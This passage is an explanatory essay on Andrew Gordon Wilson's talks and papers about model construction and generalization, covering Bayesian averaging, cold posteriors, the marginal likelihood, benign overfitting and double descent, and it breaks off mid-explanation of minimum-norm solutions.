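# Andrew Gordon Wilson's talks on model construction and generalization, 2020 to 2026

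## The talks and the question they open with

Andrew Gordon Wilson is a professor of machine learning at New York University. He studies generalization, a model's ability to predict well on examples outside its training data. He describes his aim as "a prescriptive foundation for building intelligent systems", meaning principles for choosing a model. His talks reflect his background in Bayesian statistics, which he worked in before turning to neural networks.

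Since 2020 he has put one argument to a widening set of audiences: build very large models, and do not fear that they will memorize their data, provided they also favour some solutions over others before any data arrive. The main occasions, many of which Wilson lists in a curriculum vitae, were these:

- 13 July 2020: Wilson's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction* (2020), an online tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).
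- December 2022: "When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong", at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in New Orleans devoted to ideas that disappoint in practice.
- 11 May 2024: Wilson's *How do we build a general intelligence?* (2024), a keynote in Vienna at a workshop on artificial general intelligence, part of the ICLR conference.
- September 2024: "Machine Learning is Linear Algebra", at the Simons Institute. Wilson ended it with the case for soft preferences over hard constraints.
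- 9 April 2025: "Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different", at Columbia University's *Foundations Seminar* (2025).
- April 2025, with the video online in July: a talk at the Flatiron Institute in New York against hard constraints. The abstract from LoG NYC, the workshop on learning from graphs that hosted it, extends the argument even to constraints that describe the problem perfectly.
- 10 September 2025: "Prescriptions for Universal Learning", a keynote at the AutoML conference, which Wilson (2025) announced as a talk about automation.
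- 19 September 2025: Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), a two-hour podcast interview with Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar.
- 14 January 2026: a talk at Oxford's Mathematical Institute, for which the University of Oxford (2025) posted essentially the Columbia abstract.
- February 2026: talks on epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, at RIKEN AIP (2026) in Japan, at the University of Wisconsin's SILO (2026) seminar and at a physics and AI colloquium that Bradford (2026) advertised to a machine learning mailing list.

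The 2020 tutorial and the 2024 keynote start with the same five slides in the same order, almost unchanged. Most of what Wilson has argued since builds on them.

### Three curves for the airline data

After the title comes a plot of airline passenger numbers, month by month, from 1949 to about 1961. The numbers climb, with a seasonal swing on top. Wilson asks the audience which of three functions they would fit to them:

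- a straight line, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x;
- a cubic, with four coefficients;
- a polynomial that runs up to the power 10,000, with 10,001 coefficients for fewer than 150 data points.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, the paper that sets out the slides in prose, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) report that most audiences "overwhelmingly favour" the line or the cubic. Wilson argues for the giant polynomial. Setting its surplus coefficients to zero gives either the line or the cubic, so some choice of its 10,001 coefficients describes air travel at least as well as any cubic can, and very likely better, because nobody thinks the real process is a cubic.

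He adds that a person's honest beliefs about the process behind the data should not depend on how many months of data they have. Someone who picks a cubic for twelve years of records but a richer curve for a hundred years is basing their beliefs about how air travel works on the sample size. In the interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Wilson guessed that this might be his most controversial claim. He also thinks people already act on it without noticing when they routinely train networks with tens of millions of parameters on tens of thousands of images.

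Scarfe recalled a talk from the year before at which nearly all the students chose one of the small models, and Wilson promised to change their minds by the end. "I took a poll at the end and it did shift", Wilson replied, but he gave no count. Because the students had just heard a whole talk arguing one side, the shift is evidence that Wilson persuaded some of them, but little evidence that he was right.

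The question is also incomplete, because the slide gives three formulas but no method for fitting them. A listener who assumes ordinary curve fitting is right to reject the giant polynomial.

### Why the giant polynomial looks wrong

Ordinary curve fitting picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the data points. That sum is the training error. The error that matters is the test error, which is measured the same way on points not used in the fitting. In the tutorial, Wilson defines overfitting as low training error and high test error.

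With more coefficients than points, the giant polynomial can pass through every monthly figure exactly in infinitely many ways. All of these fits have zero training error, so fitting the data gives no reason to prefer a gentle curve over one that swings sharply between months. Forecasting is worse. If time is rescaled so that the twelve years run from 0 to 1, one year past the end of the record is x = 13/12, and x¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is more than 10³⁴⁷. The forecast is nonsense unless the coefficient on that term is extremely small or other terms cancel it.

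Statisticians have a standard way to take test error apart. Imagine many data sets from the same process, with the same kind of model fitted to each. Bias is the distance between the average of those fits and the truth. Variance is how much the fits scatter around their own average. For squared error, the expected test error is an exact sum:

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise here is the part of the data that no model could predict. A straight line misses the seasonal swing every time, so its bias is high, but its variance is low because the fitted line hardly changes from one data set to the next. The giant polynomial, fitted by least squares, has little bias and enormous variance. The usual lesson is that a modeller must trade bias against variance and that the best model has intermediate flexibility, which makes a cubic look like a sensible compromise.

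Wilson accepts the equation, but in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview he called the bias-variance "trade-off" "an incredible misnomer", because nothing in it makes one term rise when the other falls. Averaging the predictions of several models can give both low bias and low variance, and he says large neural networks also have both. He grants that "overfitting is real" and that a large polynomial fitted naively overfits as people expect, but he rejects the usual remedy of using a smaller model.

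### From beliefs about weights to beliefs about functions

What the giant polynomial lacks, then, is a reason to prefer some coefficients to others. Wilson takes that reason from Bayesian probability, which the 2020 tutorial introduces with a coin of unknown bias. Call the probability of tails λ. The prior is what one believes about λ before any flips. The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips for a given λ. The posterior is the updated belief, and Bayes' rule connects them:

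posterior = likelihood × prior / marginal likelihood

If the first flip lands tails, the value of λ with the highest likelihood is 1, which means the coin will never land heads. Wilson asks the audience whether they believe that. Under a uniform prior, which treats every λ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the probability of tails on the next flip is 2/3.

The denominator, called the marginal likelihood or the evidence, matters most for the talks. It is the probability that a model would generate the observed data before learning anything from them. For a model M with parameters w and data D, it averages the likelihood over the prior: p(D|M) = ∫ p(D|M, w) p(w) dw.

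A model on which a coin is certainly fair gives each of the sixteen possible sequences of four flips a probability of 1/16. A model with an unknown bias and a uniform prior gives four tails in a row a much higher probability, 1/5, but gives each sequence with two heads and two tails only 1/30. Each model's probabilities must add up to one, so the second model, which allows for loaded coins, has less probability left for balanced results.

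The bias of a coin is something a person can have an opinion about. Hardly anyone has an opinion about the seven-thousandth coefficient of a polynomial, or about a single weight in a neural network. So Wilson turns to the functions that a prior over weights implies, which he calls the function-space view. His example is the straight line again, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, where w₀ and w₁ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each draw of the two weights gives one line. At any input x the average height of these lines is 0, and the variance is the variance of w₀ plus x² times the variance of w₁:

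Var f(x) = 1 + x²

The lines' heights have a standard deviation of 1 at x = 0 and just over 10 at x = 10, so on the slide the lines fan out from the middle. This seemingly neutral prior over two numbers therefore assumes that the function is straight, probably close to zero near the origin, and more and more uncertain away from it. The heights at inputs x and x′ have covariance 1 + xx′. The tutorial derives the general rule for any model that is a weighted sum of fixed functions φ(x). If the weights have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x′).

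Under that rule, if all 10,001 coefficients of the giant polynomial have the same standard normal prior, the variance is 1 + x² + x⁴ + … + x²⁰⁰⁰⁰. One year past the end of the airline record, the standard deviation is about 10³⁴⁸ passengers, a number so large that the choice of units hardly matters. No one believes passenger numbers are that uncertain, so by Wilson's own standard of honest belief, the giant polynomial with this prior is a worse choice than the cubic.

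Wilson and Izmailov accept the general point and write that the high-order polynomial still needs a carefully chosen prior on its coefficients. A prior that tightens as the power of x rises can control the sum, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), the position paper behind the later talks, takes this approach. So Wilson is recommending a polynomial together with a prior, while the people raising their hands have seen only the polynomial.

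### Flexibility and inductive bias

The next slide in both decks extends this to a general picture of learning. The horizontal axis represents all possible data sets. Each curve represents a model, and its height at each data set is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model would produce that data set from its prior alone. Three data sets are marked: MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten categories; and a corrupted CIFAR-10, which represents noisy data such as photographs with scrambled labels.

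Wilson draws three models as curves on these axes, and the area under each curve is one, as with the coin. The curve for a linear function is tall and narrow. It cannot represent even a quadratic, so all its probability is on a few simple data sets. A large fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, has a low, wide curve because it can produce nearly any data set, including ones with scrambled labels, and gives none of them much probability. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, also has a wide curve, but it is higher over the structured image data sets.

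Wilson and Izmailov define a model's support, or flexibility, as the range of data sets to which it gives any probability above zero. Its inductive biases are the relative probabilities it gives to different data sets within that range. They want the support to be as wide as possible, and to include even pure noise if one thinks there is any chance that the data are noise. The inductive biases then have to place most of the probability on the kinds of problem one expects to meet.

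The figure is a sketch and plots no measurements. Wilson and Izmailov say that its fully connected network is a hypothetical, very large example, and they do not consider fully connected networks poor models in general. The choice of a convolutional network as the good example is awkward in retrospect, because Wilson now argues against building hard constraints into models. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with most of its connections deleted and the rest forced to share values, and by 2025 he was using that construction as the standard example of a hard constraint. He still wants models to lean towards convolutional structure.

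Wilson warns in both slide decks that "we should not conflate flexibility and complexity". His usual example is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. In its most common version, the outputs at two inputs are strongly correlated when the inputs are close and less correlated as they move apart. This version corresponds to a sum of infinitely many basis functions and can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Yet it strongly favours smooth, slowly varying curves and often predicts well from a handful of points, so counting its parameters would not help a modeller.

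Duggar was not entirely satisfied with this. He had run into overfitting as a practitioner, and in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview he asked how anyone can know when a model has become too complex. Wilson answered that a Gaussian process is highly expressive, but few people would call it complex. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much in diagnosing a particular model. Someone with an unfamiliar model still has to find out whether its inductive biases suit the problem, and they can't tell that from its size.

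Wilson and Izmailov trace these ideas to Bayesian work on neural networks in the 1990s by David MacKay and Radford Neal, who generally wanted the model class to be as flexible as possible. The three-model figure adapts a diagram that MacKay used in 1992 to explain why the marginal likelihood has a built-in Occam's razor. In the interview, Wilson retells one of MacKay's illustrations, in which a block seems to stand behind a tree, with part of it visible on either side. There could be two blocks that happen to match in height and colour, but a two-block model could have produced many other scenes, so it gives less probability to this one. A model loses marginal likelihood by spreading its probability over data that did not occur. A model with many parameters avoids this loss if its prior concentrates on the right data sets, which is how MacKay could favour both Occam's razor and very flexible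 models.

In Wilson's telling, Neal went further and wanted models "the size of a house". He held that whenever a simple model does well, a larger one built around it can do better. His example was handwriting recognition, where there is always another odd pen stroke or ink blot to account for. Neal took a network with one hidden layer and let the number of hidden units grow without limit, shrinking the variance of each output weight in proportion so that the output's variance stayed finite. By the central limit theorem, the network's outputs then follow a Gaussian process. As a result, many researchers moved to Gaussian processes, since these took only a few lines of code and had fewer design choices to get wrong. Wilson suspects that people then forgot that these models came from infinitely wide networks, and that they were already getting good predictions on small data sets from a model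 larger than any network that fits in memory.

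## The 2020 case for averaging over many networks

In the 2020 tutorial, Wilson treats marginalization as central, rather than the priors that most people associate with the word "Bayesian". Marginalization means predicting with every setting of a model's parameters, each weighted by its posterior probability, rather than with the single best setting. Six months earlier, Wilson (2020) had written in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that marginalization is what distinguishes the Bayesian approach, "not the prior, or Bayes rule".

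For a new input x, training data D and network weights w, the prediction is an integral:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

The first factor is one network's prediction for the output y, and the second is that network's posterior probability. Ordinary training is the special case in which all the posterior probability is on a single setting of the weights, the one that training found.

In the tutorial's coin example, a single flip lands tails, and the two estimates of λ, the probability of tails, are 1 and 2/3. Under the uniform prior, both come from the same posterior density, 2λ, which peaks at λ = 1 and has the average ∫ λ · 2λ dλ = 2/3, so the gap between them comes entirely from the averaging. After n flips that all land tails, the best single estimate is still 1 and the average is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten flips and about 0.999 after a thousand. Averaging matters most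 when the data are scarce compared with what the model has to learn.

### Why it should matter most for neural networks

A network with millions of weights can fit its training data in a vast number of ways. The networks that fit well make different predictions on new examples, so averaging them can give a different result from using just one. In 2018 Wilson and four colleagues trained the same network twice from different random starting weights and looked for a path between the two solutions. They found simple curves, some with only one bend, along which the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) stayed low. Networks along such a curve agreed on the training examples but differed on the test examples.

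Wilson traces his interest in the subject to a talk at Cornell by Jorge Nocedal, who works on optimization. Nocedal showed a picture of two minima of the loss, one wide and one narrow. If the loss surface shifts slightly sideways between training and test data, the loss barely changes at the wide minimum but rises sharply at the narrow one. Someone who wants an optimizer to prefer wide minima has to define width and decide how strongly to reward it. Wilson saw that integrating over the network's parameters requires neither decision, because a wide region has more volume and so contributes more to the integral.

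### Deep ensembles, SWAG and MultiSWAG

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a realistic network, so practical methods average the predictions of a limited number of networks. The tutorial's three most important methods differ in how they choose those networks.

A deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes a simple average of the predictions of several networks that have the same architecture but start training from different random weights. The networks usually end in different basins, which are separate regions of low loss.

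SWAG, a method from Wilson's group, gets its networks from a single run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data:

1. Train to a good solution, then continue with a fairly high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the low region and don't settle.
2. Record the weights along the way and compute their mean and covariance.
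3. Treat the posterior as a Gaussian with that mean. Its covariance is half the covariance of the recorded weights and half a simplified version that keeps only each weight's own variance.
4. Draw networks from this Gaussian and average their predictions.

The justification is a theoretical result that SGD with a constant learning rate approximately samples from a Gaussian. SWAG explores one basin in some detail, whereas a deep ensemble takes one point from each of several. MultiSWAG runs SWAG from several starting points and draws networks from every one of the resulting Gaussians. In their experiments Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 from each, which gives these costs for J independent runs:

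| Method | Training runs | Networks averaged per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | J | J |
| MultiSWAG | J | 20J |

They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted in 16 ways at five strengths. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG clearly beat deep ensembles, even with many runs. On lightly blurred images, it helped mainly when there were few runs to average.

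### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Wilson's January 2020 note came out of an argument about deep ensembles. A 2019 comparison by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues had found that ensembles represented uncertainty better than several Bayesian methods, and many researchers saw ensembles as a competing approach that had won.

Wilson replied that the methods should be compared by how well they estimate the integral. Ordinary training uses one point, and an ensemble uses several good points that give different predictions. The Bayesian methods that did worse had stayed inside one basin, where networks tend to make similar predictions, so each extra one adds little. He conceded that ensembles take a lot of computation, and that the single-basin methods might be preferable when both use the same amount.

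A more principled reason to distinguish Bayesian averaging from ensembling is that they can combine models for different purposes. A Bayesian average assumes that one hypothesis is right and includes others only because the data have not yet shown which, so it converges on a single hypothesis as data accumulate. Some ensembles instead combine models to express something no single member can, and they keep doing so however much data arrive. Wilson classes deep ensembles as Bayesian because every member is a solution to the same training problem and the members will converge if the data determine a single answer.

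Wilson and Izmailov compared two methods on a regression problem small enough for them to compute the true average almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that average than a standard variational method did. The variational method fits a simple distribution to one basin, and it was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

This supports a looser claim than "ensembles are Bayesian". An ensemble weights every member equally, regardless of the size of its basin. As the number of runs grows, it converges to the mixture of solutions the optimizer tends to find, which may not be the posterior. How much that matters for a realistic network was still unknown in 2020.

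### Cold posteriors

A more damaging objection appeared at the same conference as the tutorial. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned whether the true average is worth approximating at all. Their experiments varied a temperature T, which the tutorial writes into the posterior like this:

p_T(w|D) ∝ p(D|w)^(1/T) p(w)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 1/10, a "cold" posterior, each training example counts as if it occurred ten times, so the probability concentrates around the weights that fit best. Wenzel and colleagues also raised the prior to the power 1/T, which for a Gaussian prior multiplies its variance by T.

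If the model and prior are right, the true posterior, T = 1, should predict best on average. But for a small image network on CIFAR-10, it predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, while temperatures below 1/10, down to 1/10,000, did much better. For a network classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found cold posteriors in many earlier successes of Bayesian deep learning, in one case because of a programming mistake. If the true posterior is poor, they asked, "what is the use of more accurate approximations?" In another experiment, the best temperature fell as networks got deeper and wider, which fits poorly with the view that averaging helps the largest models most.

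One of Wilson's three main replies was that Wenzel and colleagues had scaled the prior badly. They had given every weight a variance of 1, and networks drawn from that prior each put nearly all images in one or two classes. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this behaviour with an even wider prior and called it an artefact of the scale. It goes away with a smaller variance, and a modest amount of data also corrects it. But Wenzel and colleagues had tried several variances, and cold posteriors performed better at all of them.

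Wilson also suggested that they might have averaged within too few basins. That is possible, but their sampler used a cyclical schedule from a paper Wilson co-wrote, and he described that method in his January note as a way to explore several basins.

His broadest reply was that every model is misspecified, meaning wrong in some respect, so it would be surprising if T = 1 were exactly the best setting. He would learn T from data, much as one learns the noise level. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the best temperature should be so far below 1. Statisticians who temper misspecified models have mostly argued for temperatures above 1, to stop the posterior from becoming confident too fast. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that the theory is easier for temperatures above 1, though they cite cases where a lower temperature helps.

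They also argued that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues called this argument wrong. It works for regression with Gaussian noise, where raising the likelihood to a power only changes the noise variance. It fails in classification because the powered probabilities no longer add up to one and the correction depends on the weights. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) offered a more specific defence in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. Standard priors assume far more label noise than carefully labelled collections such as CIFAR-10 contain, and a lower temperature can bring the model closer to what people believe about those labels.

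### What a nearly exact average showed

Settling the dispute required a much better approximation to the true posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which Wilson coauthored, produced one by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's specialized chips. The method treats the weights as a particle sliding over a surface whose shape comes from the posterior, and records its position at intervals. Given enough time, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. Each sample for CIFAR-10 took about 70,000 steps, and each step required a pass through the whole training set. The full run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, so nobody proposed it as a practical method.

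At T = 1 the average predicted more accurately than ordinary training and than an ensemble of 50 networks, on two image collections and the film reviews. On the reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy than any other temperature they tried. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, which adds randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training images, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared. Augmentation gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, and a lower temperature partly makes up for that.

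The 2021 study supported the ordinary posterior, but mostly not for the reasons Wilson had given a year earlier. Augmentation was not among his main replies, and T = 1 worked about as well as any other setting. Augmentation also cannot explain Wenzel and colleagues' result on film reviews, because they used none there. On that data, the new study used a different sampler and a much narrower prior, with a variance of 1/40, so Wilson's complaint about the prior's scale may have been right in that case.

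The study also found that ensembles' predictions were closer to the true average than those of standard variational methods, as Wilson had argued, but still recognizably different from it. They were about as close as those of a low-compute sampler that adds noise to SGD. One long Monte Carlo run did almost as well as several. This suggests that much of the useful disagreement between networks lies within connected regions of the posterior, and that separate basins matter less than the tutorial's pictures imply.

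The most damaging result for the 2020 case came from corrupted images. The nearly exact average did worst of all the methods tested on the same 16 kinds of corruption that Wilson and Izmailov had used to demonstrate MultiSWAG, and under heavy corruption even a single ordinary network beat it. So it is hard to attribute MultiSWAG's success on such images to a closer approximation of the true average.

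Averaging can hurt here if, for example, one pixel is black in every training image. The data then carry no information about the weights attached to that pixel, so they remain as random under the posterior as under the prior. These weights have no effect while the pixel stays black, but if noise brightens it, every network in the average adds its own random response. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have shrunk them to nearly zero.

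### Explaining the data and predicting new data

Wilson presented these results at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2022. In the abstract of his talk, *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong*, he writes that he and his colleagues "were surprised" to find that high-quality Bayesian inference often gives much worse predictions when the data shift. The other half of the talk was about the marginal likelihood, which set the height of the curves in the 2020 figure comparing three models.

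Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, with Wilson as senior author, had argued in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) that the marginal likelihood is the wrong measure for choosing between trained models, because it measures how well the prior explains the data rather than how well the posterior will predict new data.

In the coin example, the marginal likelihood can be higher for the model that is less accurate about the next flip. Suppose the true chance of tails is 0.7 and 20 flips give 14 tails. One model fixes the chance of tails at 0.6, and the other starts from the uniform prior and updates on the flips. The fixed model gives the observed sequence about 2.6 times the probability that the updating model does, so its marginal likelihood is higher. But for the next flip, the updating model now gives tails a probability of 15/22, or about 0.68, which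 is much closer to the truth than 0.6.

The reason is visible when one writes the log of the marginal likelihood as a sum over the data points in order:

log p(D|M) = Σᵢ log p(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁, M)

Each term scores the model's prediction of one point from the points before it. The early terms penalize a model whose first predictions are vague, even if it learns fast and predicts very well by the end. Lotfi and colleagues found that across neural network architectures the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. The marginal likelihood can also overfit. A prior that puts all its weight on one badly overfitted solution gets a very high score, because it predicts exactly the data that occurred.

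They also point out that the log marginal likelihood equals the average fit of individual networks drawn from the posterior, minus a penalty for how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The formula gives no credit for useful disagreement among the networks, which was Wilson's main reason for averaging them.

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms and score the model only on later points, after it has had a chance to learn. They warn that a model tuned against this conditional score can still overfit to it. A later ICLR blog-track post, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, questioned how well the remedy works in deep learning. Lotfi and colleagues still recommend the full marginal likelihood for comparing fixed scientific hypotheses. General relativity beat its rivals on Mercury's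 orbit this way, because it predicted that orbit precisely and could not have accommodated many others.

Given the correction, the height of a curve in the 2020 figure still shows how probable a dataset is under a model before training, but it does not predict how well the trained model will perform.

### The cost, and what Wilson still defends

The tutorial claimed that Bayesian networks were beating ordinary training "without significant overhead". The overhead claim was roughly true of training with SWAG, though a prediction that averages 20 networks needs 20 passes instead of one. It was true of MultiSWAG only in comparison with an ensemble that already requires several full trainings. Ten SWAG runs, with 20 networks averaged from each, require ten trainings and 200 networks per prediction. That is practical for the small image networks of 2020. With a language model of many billions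 of weights, few organizations could pay for ten trainings, and averaging even 20 copies would multiply the computation for every answer by about 20.

More recent evidence gives little reason to extend the claim to such models. In *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, Fortuin (2026) told a workshop in March 2026 that the exact marginal likelihood still usually can't be computed and that practical Bayesian inference relies on approximations. In a September 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Wilson maintained that SWAG takes little compute to train but made no similar claim for large language models. He said that researchers had found the easy gains between about 2015 and 2020, and that going well beyond them would take something like a ten-year moonshot, which he thinks is worth funding. He called Bayesian methods "a victim of their own success" and said that they remain common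 in fields such as materials engineering.

Wilson still supports averaging in principle. Asked about marginalization, he repeated that the prior is not what makes a method Bayesian, and that training one network amounts to claiming certainty about which solution is right when many are consistent with the data. Larger models have more such solutions, which makes relying on one harder to justify, so he thinks the motivation for averaging is stronger for today's models than for almost any others. "I don't know how anyone could not be a Bayesian", he said. But he also conceded that the role of uncertainty about which solution is right is less clear in language models, and that a developer with fixed compute and almost unlimited data may do better to train on more data than to average.

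## The case that deep learning's puzzles are not peculiar to it

Most people who use neural networks train a single network rather than averaging the predictions of several. That network often has more parameters than training examples, yet it predicts well on new data. Wilson's more recent talks are about why this works, and he thinks principles older than deep learning explain it. Many researchers have thought otherwise, largely because of one experiment.

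### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the true labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard image networks on them. The networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images, but did no better than chance on test images. The same networks classify new images well when trained on the true labels, with no change in size or optimizer.

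Classical learning theory has trouble with this. It measures a model class's capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low for the number of examples, every model in the class probably has a training error close to its true error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random labels rule out the idea that training only reaches a small, simple part of what a network can represent. If training did that, training error and true error would have to be close on random labels too. True error is necessarily high there, so training error would also be high, but it was almost zero.

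Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common ways of discouraging complicated solutions: data augmentation, a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which disables random units during training. The networks did slightly worse but still generalized well. In their 2016 paper, they concluded that researchers had yet to discover "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and they held to this in 2021.

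Noisy data make the difficulty worse. If even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of examples, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between training and true error, however much data it is trained on. Benign overfitting is the ability to fit noise perfectly and still predict well. In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues called it "one of the key mysteries uncovered by deep learning methodology".

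### A penalty that grows with the order

In his 2025 position paper, Wilson replies that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He means that benign overfitting, the success of overparametrization and double descent also occur outside deep learning, and that existing theory accounts for them. He doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, or that he was the first to reproduce these effects in other models.

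His unifying idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference that makes some solutions less favoured without ruling any out. His running example is a large polynomial, f(x, w) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, with this loss:

loss = −log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The first term measures how well the curve fits the data, and the second penalizes coefficients on higher powers more heavily. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 8 to the penalty if it is on x³ and about a million if it is on x²⁰. A cubic model rules out x²⁰, while this one can still use it if fitting the data requires it.

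In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a normal prior on wⱼ with variance 1/(2γʲ). This prior largely fixes the giant polynomial for the airline data. With γ = 2, the prior standard deviation one year past the end of the record drops from about 10³⁴⁸ to about 1.1. But the fix only works up to x = √γ, which for this γ is about five years past the record. Beyond that, the powers of x outgrow the penalty and the standard deviation becomes huge again, so the modeller still has to choose γ based on how far ahead the forecast goes.

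Wilson uses the same idea to challenge a standard textbook example, in which the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate order. He attributes this result to the textbook's prior, which gives every coefficient the same variance. Rasmussen and Ghahramani had shown in 2000 that the marginal likelihood can favour high-order models if the variances shrink with order.

He overstates one detail when he writes that if the data lie on a straight line, the model will set every coefficient above the first power to zero. For a quadratic fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) with γ = 2, the line y = x has a penalty of 2, but the curve y = ⅔x + ⅓x² also passes through both points and has a penalty of only 4/3. A squared penalty shrinks the higher coefficients without removing them. A larger γ brings the curve closer to the line, and a third point on the line would force the quadratic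 to be straight.

Wilson compared a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial and a penalized 15th-order polynomial on three regression problems, with training sets of different sizes. Over 100 fits, the penalized version did at least as well as the others on every problem and at every size. A penalized 150th-order polynomial gave reasonable fits to both simple and complex structured data, and also fitted pure noise exactly.

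These are toy problems, but Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, report a similar pattern. They fitted polynomials to three target functions, varying the number of terms and the strength of the preference for low orders. With fewer terms than data points, they had to tune the number of terms carefully. With many more terms than data points, any large number worked, and the strength of the preference mattered much less.

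### Benign overfitting

Wilson and Izmailov repeated the random-label experiment in 2020 with a Gaussian process. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 10.4% on the test images, which is about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, its test accuracy was 54.3%. So a model that is not a neural network can also memorize noise and still learn from real labels.

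With the true labels, however, the model fitted only 72.8% of the training images. This run therefore does not reproduce the most surprising part of the original finding, that a model can fit real photographs perfectly and still predict well. The position paper describes a closer match, in which a Gaussian process fits CIFAR-10 with no training error as Wilson alters more and more of the labels. Its test performance and marginal likelihood both decline steadily.

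Few of Wilson's opponents would deny that simpler models can overfit benignly. Bartlett and colleagues called benign overfitting a mystery and studied it in linear regression in the same paper. Whether a preference for simplicity explains it is a harder question, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation leaves a gap. A classical theorem links the simplicity of a whole model class to a small difference between training and true error, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. Simplicity also depends on how one describes a function. For example, sin(50x) takes many terms when written in powers of x, but only one when written in sine waves.

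Wilson would answer with generalization bounds that loosen as a trained model's compressed size grows. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if some compressible model fits the data, which is again an assumption about the data. They are right at least about the polynomial, which predicts well when the data follow a smooth curve because its penalty favours such curves. Wilson agrees that learning always needs assumptions, so his case depends on whether compressible models fit real data.

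### Overparametrization

Gaussian processes show that a model can have many parameters without being complicated. A model can also be flexible with few parameters, since the family sin(αx) has infinite capacity with only one.

Wilson also makes the stronger claim that, after training, a larger network can take less memory to store than a smaller one because it has found a more compressible solution. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, he suggested that a model with 7 billion parameters often beats one with 1 billion mainly because it is more strongly biased toward simple solutions, though he added that he might be wrong. He argued that developers can often train a small model to imitate a large one, so good parameter settings must exist for the small model that ordinary training failed to find. This is evidence that lack of flexibility was not what held the small model back, but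 the large model may have done better just because it was easier to optimize. Wilson also notes that many language models have fewer parameters than training examples, so they are not overparametrized.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error may fall, rise and then fall again. The peak comes at about the size where the model can first fit the training data exactly. Past that point every model has almost no training error, so a better fit can't be why the larger ones predict better. Wilson infers that some preference other than the one for fitting the data must strengthen with size. He traces this pattern back to at least 1989, thirty years before it became famous.

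Wilson and Izmailov trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after reshuffling 20% of the labels. With ordinary training, test error showed a clear hump as width increased. Averaging within one basin reduced the hump, and MultiSWAG removed it, so increasing a network's size doesn't inevitably produce one. Other researchers have shown that a well-tuned penalty on the weights can also reduce the hump.

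To explain the second descent, Wilson uses effective dimensionality, a count of the parameter directions that the data actually determine:

N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction. A direction adds nearly 1 to the number of effective parameters if its curvature is far above α, and nearly 0 if it is far below. With α = 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give about 1.5 effective parameters. In Wilson's networks, this number rises until the model can fit the training data, then falls along with the test error.

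The linear case is easier to follow. Suppose n data points and d features give the equations Xw = y, with d greater than n. Infinitely many weight vectors fit exactly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm:

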